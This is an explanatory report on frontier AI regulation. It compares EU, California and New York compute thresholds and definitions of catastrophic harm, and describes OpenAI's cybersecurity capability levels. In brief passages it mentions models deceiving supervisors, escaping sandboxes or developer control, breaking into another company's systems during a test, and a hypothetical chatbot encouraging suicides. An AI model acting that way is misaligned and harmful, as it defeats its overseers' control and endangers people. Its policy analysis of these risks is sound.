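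In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI examined AI systems used in companies, 106 of them according to AgentScout's *EU AI Act Countdown* (2026). It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not. It could not classify the remaining 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

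Both studies predate the final text, so neither could account for the filter. The same is true of the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), which contains 147 systems related to regulated products and 75 related to Annex III. The institute cautions that medical devices may be overrepresented among the products. The filter would presumably have removed some of the 75 from the high-risk category, but not those that profile people.

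*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, is the largest study since the Act entered into force and covers 628 German AI startups. The researchers combined legal expertise with classification by a language model and checked the results by hand. They found that the share of high-risk startups significantly exceeded the Commission's original assumptions. They classified only the highest-risk use of each startup's AI, so a company with one high-risk product and nine harmless ones would count as high-risk. The share of high-risk startups is therefore likely to be larger than the share of high-risk systems.

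The German AI association KI Bundesverband used the 2022 survey to argue that the high-risk category was far too wide. It said legislators had underestimated how many companies would bear the costs, and that small firms with less skilled staff would struggle most. It also reported that 73% of the venture capital investors surveyed expected the Act to make European AI startups less competitive, though ActuIA puts the number of participating funds at only seven. appliedAI added that unclear classifications slow investment even in systems that turn out not to be high-risk.

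A category can cover a high share of systems without being too wide, because the listed uses may simply be common. If a third of startups build software that decides who gets a job or a loan, the Commission's forecast was wrong, but the software is no less risky. The argument about uncertainty is stronger, because an honest provider may be unable to tell whether its product is on the list. The narrower definition of "safety component" and the Commission's long list of examples should reduce this uncertainty but cannot remove it entirely, because classification often depends on details of how a system works and what customers do with its output. In the study of 628 startups, missing details of this kind limited automated classification and made it harder for human reviewers to check the results.

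## Which models count as frontier models

The EU's high-risk category depends on what people use an AI system for. That suits a tool with a single use, such as ranking CVs, but people use the largest general-purpose models for almost everything, and any of those uses could lead to a catastrophe. Several laws therefore attach duties to the most advanced models themselves, often called frontier models. Most of these laws identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

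California's law defines a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. This gave lawmakers a reason to doubt the measure, since the definition excludes those models.

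### Why compute, and how to estimate it

More training compute has usually produced a more capable model. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the definitions in California's law every year. It must consider how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

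The standard estimate for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The table applies these figures to four invented models, each trained on 20 trillion tokens.

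| Parameters | Training compute | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 8.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 800 billion | 9.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the estimate. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, so developers have to add it separately.

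### The EU's presumption

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities.

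A provider can contest this presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account its benchmark results, size and number of users. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act.

A company that modifies someone else's model usually does not take on these duties. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25. Very few modifications are this large, and a company could make a model much more dangerous with a small amount of extra training without becoming its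 provider.

### The American definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, counts a foundation model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each built on the last and each using another 10^25. After the second update, the total is exactly 10^26, which is still not over the threshold. The third update brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the resulting model a frontier model, although it used no more operations than either of the earlier updates.

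A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The developer must also have used, or intend to use, that much compute itself, so a startup that uses less to fine-tune another company's frontier model does not qualify. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

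Legislators made the definition narrower and harder to change as the bill advanced. A California Assembly committee first added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Later amendments, listed in another California Assembly analysis, raised the figure to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the bill covered. Instead, the Department of Technology conducts an annual review and can recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definition.

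New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December brought it close to California's law, replacing the spending test with a $500 million revenue test and using the same training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes a frontier AI law that Illinois has since enacted.

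The federal government briefly used the same threshold for exports. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights (the learned parameters) of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, as well as the weights of closed models less powerful than the best open ones. This second exemption would have grown as open models improved, without officials revising it. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

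| Rule | Compute line | Further tests | A model trained with 6 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Provider may rebut; Commission may designate below the line | Presumed to have systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million revenue for most duties | Not a frontier model |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | $500 million revenue | Not a frontier model |
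| US export rule (withdrawn) | 10^26 or more | Closed weights only, if more powerful than the best open model | No licence needed |

### What Anthropic's disclosure means for coverage

The EU presumption probably still covers most of Anthropic's recent models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, quotes the company as adding that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. But a model falls below the EU's line only if it used less than a tenth of that amount. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities if it was among the best in the world.

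California's law can cover Anthropic without covering a particular Claude model. Training a single frontier model makes a company a frontier developer, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one. Anthropic is almost certainly a large frontier developer. It has published a compliance framework under SB 53, and its statement concerned "most" of its 2026 models, so some may be above the threshold. One commenter replying to backslashN guessed that these include Mythos and Fable, the company's largest models.

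That status has limited effect because the main duties concern frontier models. A large frontier developer's safety framework only has to apply to its frontier models. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents involving its frontier models. Whistleblower protection also depends largely on "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk from a frontier model. So if Anthropic released the most capable model in the world, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, California law would not require it to publish a transparency report on that model.

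The gap is wider for a company that has never crossed the threshold, because it would not be a frontier developer at all, no matter how capable its models are or how much revenue it has.

Some of these models may count as frontier models after all under California's rule for counting compute. According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company's figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It is less clear whether they also include the compute used for every earlier version a model was built on, as the California definition requires. A company that keeps training the same model for a year could pass 10^26 operations under the statute even if the compute added for each release is below that threshold.

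### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that as computing improved and investment grew, more models could cross the threshold and the law could reach beyond the best-resourced companies. In the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature finds that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But that finding does not cover models that were advancing the frontier, as some of Anthropic's were.

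The main reason is that training has become more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of capability was falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year, and less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, it will take about 25 months to drop below the threshold. The commenter on backslashN's post guessed that new methods had produced a threefold gain during 2026, but only Anthropic and its rivals know the real figure.

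Because of efficiency gains, a model trained with just under a fixed threshold of compute in 2026 can do far more than one trained with the same amount in 2024. These gains do not by themselves bring frontier models below the threshold, since companies can use the savings to train still better models with as much compute as before. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

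Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), is harder to count. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text, this adds 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of synthetic data towards a model's total, but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher. California's definition counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", but a newly trained student is not obviously a modification of its teacher. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

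Reasoning models improve their answers by working through a problem at length before responding, and the compute this takes is not training compute. If a company lets the same model think ten times longer, the model's legal status does not change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of capability.

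Kaplan's post suggests how much models can improve after the first stage of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the post's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. After that first stage they were almost equally good at predicting text, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored only 137. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development by this measure of text prediction. The comparison bears only indirectly on compute thresholds, because the reinforcement learning behind o1 and o3 counts as training compute in California and the EU. Still, a law based only on the first stage would have treated GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3.

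### Alternatives to compute

Capability tests measure something closer to what lawmakers care about. Kaplan prefers them for pacing development, and the EU already uses benchmark results when it designates models. They have two drawbacks if they alone decide which models a law covers. A developer cannot know the results before training, so it cannot tell whether it needs to prepare to comply. The results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, and the developer usually does the testing.

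More efficient training would be less likely to take a company outside a spending test, at least if the test covered everything the company spends on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs a small fraction of that. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. Most of the money evidently goes to other uses, such as experiments and serving customers, so a company's total spending can quadruple while each of its models stays below 10^26 operations.

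A test based on the cost of one model works less well. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. For fine-tuned models, the cost threshold was $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, the cost test could only narrow the bill's coverage, and would have narrowed it further as computing became cheaper.

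Rules could also cover a company instead of a model. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists six signs of scale. Training compute is one, and the others include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI and more than 500 employees working on AI. To be covered, a company must also control systems with frontier capabilities. Without that condition, the measure might regulate a bank with a large AI department as if it were OpenAI. In a similar proposal that the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January, a new state commission would define the capability threshold.

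Tests based on company size cover a large developer whose best model was cheap to train, but they miss a small developer with a dangerous model. California's revenue test already has this weakness. A lab that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells no product may have almost no revenue, so it avoids most of the law's duties even if it trained its model with well over 10^26 operations.

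Compute is easiest to defend as a first filter. Regulators can use it to decide which developers to look at before a model exists, then use tests to decide what each model requires. The EU's presumption works roughly like this. California uses 10^26 operations as the only criterion for which models its law covers, which is hard to defend. Anthropic's disclosure also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so specialists who had studied the question for years would have placed some models on the wrong side of the threshold.

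California could lower its threshold to 10^25, which would bring in more models, while the revenue test would still exempt small companies from most of the duties. Or it could keep 10^26 as the test of who is a frontier developer and apply the duties to that developer's most capable models, whatever their training compute. The second option fits the problem better because it would not need revising with every gain in efficiency, though it would still miss a company that never trained a model above 10^26.

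Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* prefers the narrow SB 53 to the "heavy-handed" SB 1047, but adds that SB 53's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

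### Has anyone stayed below on purpose?

No developer is known to have kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid a law. Anthropic attributes its low training compute figures to better algorithms, and it publishes detailed safety reports on its major models. It also had little to gain from staying below California's threshold, because the duties there mostly require disclosures it already makes. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to detect, however, since companies rarely publish their training compute and an efficient model looks the same whatever the developer's motive. The incentive would grow if California attached more demanding duties to the same threshold.

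California may soon change which companies its AI safety rules cover. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order a shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), "all AI companies" would have to follow the baseline standards. Read literally, that would remove the compute problem by covering everyone, including the startups that legislators had deliberately left out. The Department of Technology's first review of the present definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

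## What counts as catastrophic harm

California's annual review covers the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". That last term determines which dangers a large developer has to plan for, because its safety framework only has to address catastrophic risks. Its transparency reports only have to summarise its assessments of those risks. Other laws and company policies use similar terms, such as "critical harm", "severe harm" and "systemic risk". Some set no minimum number of victims, while OpenAI's minimum is in the thousands.

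### The definitions side by side

SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the text on AGORA, this meant mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage. The definition also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The bill did not define "mass casualties". Its successor, SB 53, specifies a number of casualties and has no catch-all for other harms.

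New York's first definition, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set "critical harm" at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with California's text almost verbatim, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the bill but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed the resulting amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Their definition of catastrophic risk, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), is nearly identical to California's.

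The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without giving figures. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The impact may come from a model's reach, or from its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, names four such risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess these four and look for others.

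OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of a catastrophe. Meta's 2025 frontier safety framework described catastrophic outcomes as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, without a number. Google DeepMind's framework refers to severe harm, also without a number, and lists the capability levels at which a model might cause it.

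The table compares the legal definitions with OpenAI's.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Causal link | Listed pathways | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Caused or materially enabled | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparable grave harms | Publicly accessible information; harm by other software that the model did not materially help |
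| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Material contribution, in a single incident | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or listed crimes; evading control | As above, plus lawful federal activity and lost share value |
| RAISE as signed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Caused or materially enabled, with a stricter test if a human inflicts the harm | CBRN weapons; crimes by a model without human intervention | None listed |
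| EU "systemic risk" | No number | No number | Specific to the most advanced capabilities | Four named risks; others possible | None listed |
| OpenAI "severe harm" | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | A plausible risk that the model newly creates | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Harms that are neither immediate nor irreversible |

### The parts of California's definition

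Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things the law lists.

These conditions must all be met, though not every summary makes this clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as if each were enough alone. On that reading, a model that escaped its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone.

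The law's definition requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but defines neither word. "Foreseeable" leaves out dangers nobody could reasonably have anticipated. "Material" is harder to apply to rare disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, twice California's threshold, but a developer could argue that so small a probability is not material. If a court agreed, the definition would leave out some of the largest disasters it was presumably meant to cover.

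A model must contribute materially to the harm, but it does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. New York's original bill set a stricter test for harm inflicted by a human. It required that the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, that the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and that better design, security or safety procedures could have prevented or reduced the harm. California's test is easier to meet, but it still leaves out trivial help, such as correcting the grammar in a terrorist's notes.

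California also excludes risks from information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion also would not clearly apply to a model that combined fragments from thirty obscure papers into one working protocol, since nobody had published the information in that form.

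The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough. The law does not specify whether a serious injury can be psychological. "Property" includes intangible property, but a fall in a company's share price does not count. It is less clear whether shops that lose a week's sales in a power cut have lost "property". RAISE as signed referred to damages to "rights in money or property", and OpenAI refers to "economic damage", which more obviously includes lost sales.

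The harm must arise from a single incident, a term the law does not define. The deaths can be spread over time, as when a virus released on one day kills people for months. But the condition seems to leave out harm that builds up through many separate conversations or crimes, however large the total. SB 1047, by contrast, included damage from a "series of cyberattacks".

Harm counts as catastrophic only if the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or does something without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. Expert help for a bioterrorist therefore counts, but expert help for hackers who supervise the attack does not. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. A court might decide that a model tricked into helping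 hackers has evaded its developer's control, but "evading control" more naturally describes a model acting on its own.

The list also leaves out many accidents. Suppose a chemical company lets a model run its plant, and the model misjudges a pressure reading and causes an explosion that kills 200 people. The explosion would probably not count in California, because the model did not make a weapon, disobey anyone or do anything resembling murder. Under Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, however, systemic risks can include "major accidents".

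California's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition of catastrophic risk but uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model", so it also protects safety staff at a frontier developer who report such a risk from one of the developer's smaller models.

### Four cases

The definitions concern risks, so the question in each case below is whether a developer that foresaw the event would have to treat it as catastrophic, assuming the law covers both the developer and the model.

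1. A man with little training gets expert help from a chatbot to make a virus. It kills 300 people and seriously injures 500.
2. A model breaks into a power company's systems with almost no human supervision. Nobody is hurt, but the damage comes to $800 million.
3. A criminal group sets a model to phone people and pose as their bank. It works unsupervised and steals $60,000 from each of 20,000 people, or $1.2 billion in total.
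4. Over a year, 120 people take their own lives after long conversations with a chatbot that seems to have encouraged their despair.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53, and RAISE as amended | RAISE as signed | EU | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not at this size |
| $800 million cyberattack | Yes | No | No | Probably | No |
| 20,000 frauds | Probably | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |
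| 120 suicides | Possibly | No | Possibly | Possibly | No |

The regimes come closest to agreeing on the outbreak. Its 800 victims fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "thousands", but this probably makes little difference, because OpenAI tests what a model can help someone do, and a model that can help a novice start this outbreak could presumably help with a larger one. New York's original bill would have required the developer to judge whether the attacker's conduct was a probable consequence of releasing the model, which is hard when almost no user would attempt it.

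The cyberattack's $800 million in losses exceeds SB 1047's $500 million threshold, even after the inflation adjustment the bill required, but falls short of the $1 billion threshold in the later state laws. It is also only 1/250 of $200 billion, the lowest figure that could reasonably count as "hundreds of billions". The EU Code mentions "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure, and sets no minimum loss.

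In the fraud case, the total is above $1 billion and theft by false pretence is one of California's listed crimes. Only the single-incident condition excludes the scheme. If the same model had emptied the same 20,000 accounts by breaking into one bank, the theft would have counted. A prosecutor could argue that the whole scheme was one incident, but this would be difficult because victims received different calls on different days. New York's original definition had no such condition, though its stricter causal test would have applied to the criminals who set up the scheme.

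The frauds might count as harmful manipulation under the EU Code, which mentions deception and personalised targeting of large populations. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If a much weaker model can imitate a bank employee well enough, a provider can argue that its frontier model adds nothing new.

The suicides do not meet two of California's conditions, because they are separate incidents and encouraging suicide is not on the list of crimes. New York's original bill might have applied, since it covered any crime in the penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A court would still have had to decide whether a chatbot acts without "meaningful human intervention" while a user is replying to it. The EU's Code names four systemic risks and requires signatories to look for others, drawing on a list that includes risks to public mental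 health. But the provider decides whether this risk qualifies as systemic, and could again point out that people also form attachments to weaker chatbots.

It would also be hard to prove that the chatbot contributed. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. To find 120 additional deaths, researchers would have to examine the conversations or compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

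### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and the EU kept it

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. It set risk levels for each and limited which models the company could release. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version that tracks three areas, not including persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

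Under the new version, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that a capability has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI said it removed persuasion because persuasion did not fit the criteria and many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. Persuasion probably fits the last criterion least well. Propaganda may change how people vote, but it usually does so over months, and other people can answer it. Its worst effects, such as a loss of trust in elections, are also hard to measure in deaths or dollars.

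Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI still planned to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to monitor released models for violations. But these measures apply mainly to what customers do with a model. The old framework had required OpenAI to test how persuasive a model was before releasing it, and a high enough result could have stopped the release. Experts were divided over the change. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas "are being downgraded and excluded".

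The final Code, which the European Commission published three months later, still listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. The third draft had also listed it, and the evaluator METR based its example *Safety and Security Framework* on that draft. The Code includes manipulation on the grounds that a model's ability to persuade, deceive and target individuals "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". Recital 110 of the Act supports this by including harm to democratic processes and the spread of false content among systemic risks. The EU set no minimum number of deaths, so its drafters did not have to express the harm from a manipulated election in casualties.

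The EU still defines harmful manipulation fairly narrowly, as the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A chatbot that flatters one lonely user into a delusion is not obviously targeting either group, so the four named risks largely leave out the suicides in the fourth case.

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, so it has to assess a risk for the EU that it had just removed from its own framework. It has since written a separate document for frontier safety laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines systemic risk as including "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". The definition combines the EU's term with wording from California's law. A company can thus add its preferred threshold to a legal category that has none, although the word "including" means the definition could also cover smaller harms.

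Google DeepMind, by contrast, added an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that assign some people to a group without AI and others to conversations with a model under explicit or non-explicit steering. Researchers measure people's attitudes beforehand, then test whether their attitudes and behaviour have changed. They also record how often the model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. These experiments weaken the argument that persuasion is impossible to measure. They do not answer OpenAI's other objections, because a measurable change of opinion in a study does not show that persuasion could cause thousands of deaths.

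The California and New York laws do not list manipulation. A model that swung an election by deceiving millions of voters would pose no catastrophic risk under either law unless the deception also led to the required deaths or property damage through one of the listed kinds of conduct.

### The case for high numbers

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many smaller risks. This is a sensible way to use a small team of specialists, because testing whether a model can help make a virus takes virologists and months of work. A company that applied the same process to every possible harm would probably do it badly.

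A high threshold also suits harms that ordinary law handles poorly. A company that contributes to five deaths can compensate the families, and the risk of a lawsuit gives it a reason to be careful. No company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so lawsuits do much less to deter one, and rules that apply before the harm occurs matter more.

Stating a number also gives developers legal certainty. A developer could not tell whether "mass casualties" in SB 1047 meant 10 people or 1,000, and the catch-all for comparable harms made the limit even vaguer. The vagueness mattered because the bill would have prohibited some releases. New York's original bill would have too, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

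A precise casualty threshold gives less certainty than it seems to when a rule concerns future risks. Nobody can predict whether an attack would kill 40 people or 60, so the difference between California's 50 and New York's original 100 hardly affects what a developer has to plan for. A threshold of several thousand would matter more, because it could change which kinds of event a developer prepares for. California's SB 53 also leaves "material", "serious injury" and "single incident" undefined.

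Certainty is also less necessary in SB 53 because the law mostly requires disclosure. It does not prohibit a release, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed several definitions and added exemptions "to address opposition concerns", removed independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Each concession may have helped the bill pass, but together they gave California a narrow definition and mild duties. A broader definition would have placed fairly little extra burden on developers because the duties are so mild.

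### What high numbers leave out

Ordinary law is weakest when harm is spread across many people. The family of one person who died by suicide may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused the death, and someone who lost $60,000 may not find out which model made the call. The developer is much better placed to investigate because it has the conversations and can look for patterns across millions of users. This is a strong reason to require it to assess such harms, even if no single incident is large.

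Some proposals cover much more than deaths and fraud. The proposed California ballot measure *AI Worker Protection* would require frontier companies to identify, prevent and mitigate "externalized harms", such as workers losing their jobs and income. Job losses can be enormous in total, but they would be awkward to treat as a catastrophic risk because they may come from a model working as intended, and a safety team has no obvious test for how many are too many. Taxes, unemployment insurance and labour law seem better suited to handling them.

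The EU Code partly avoids the problem by using different thresholds for planning and reporting. A provider plans for systemic risks, but it must report even a single death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental health within 15 days. These reports could reveal a pattern, such as a growing number of suicides, that no one had classified as systemic in advance. The EU's broad definition has its own weakness, however, because signatories write the criteria for whether a systemic risk is acceptable. A provider may have to consider a risk to public mental health and then conclude, by its own criteria, that the risk is acceptable.

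The simplest improvement to California's definition would be to count harms from the same cause over twelve months as one incident. The definition would then cover the frauds without lowering the $1 billion threshold, but it would not cover the suicides unless the legislature also widened the list of conduct. It would also have to count only harm that would not have happened without the AI, since a product with hundreds of millions of users will have more than 50 deaths among them every year for unrelated reasons.

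## Autonomy and critical cyber capability at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm". It separately describes how capable a model must be before each safeguard becomes mandatory. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and barred them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The meaning of an ambiguous phrase in a company's framework can therefore become a legal question.

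In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed over whether one safeguard depended on a model's autonomy. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test, and critics argued that the models had reached the framework's highest level.

### High and Critical

The April 2025 version of the framework sets two capability thresholds in each area it tracks. OpenAI describes a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical capability as one that presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A model with a High capability needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but one with a Critical capability needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

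The table gives the thresholds for cybersecurity.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Secure the model against theft; prevent misuse before external release; guard against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
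| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving the people who supervise it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from 2025, noted that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This is because a model skilled at breaking into computers might also be able to escape the sandbox, the isolated environment in which OpenAI runs it.

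OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends a level. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. Test scores alone don't determine the level, because the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

### Does a High rating trigger the safeguard by itself?

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, and it succeeded in 80% of the attack scenarios on simulated networks. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not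 rule this out.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without the required safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of the law.

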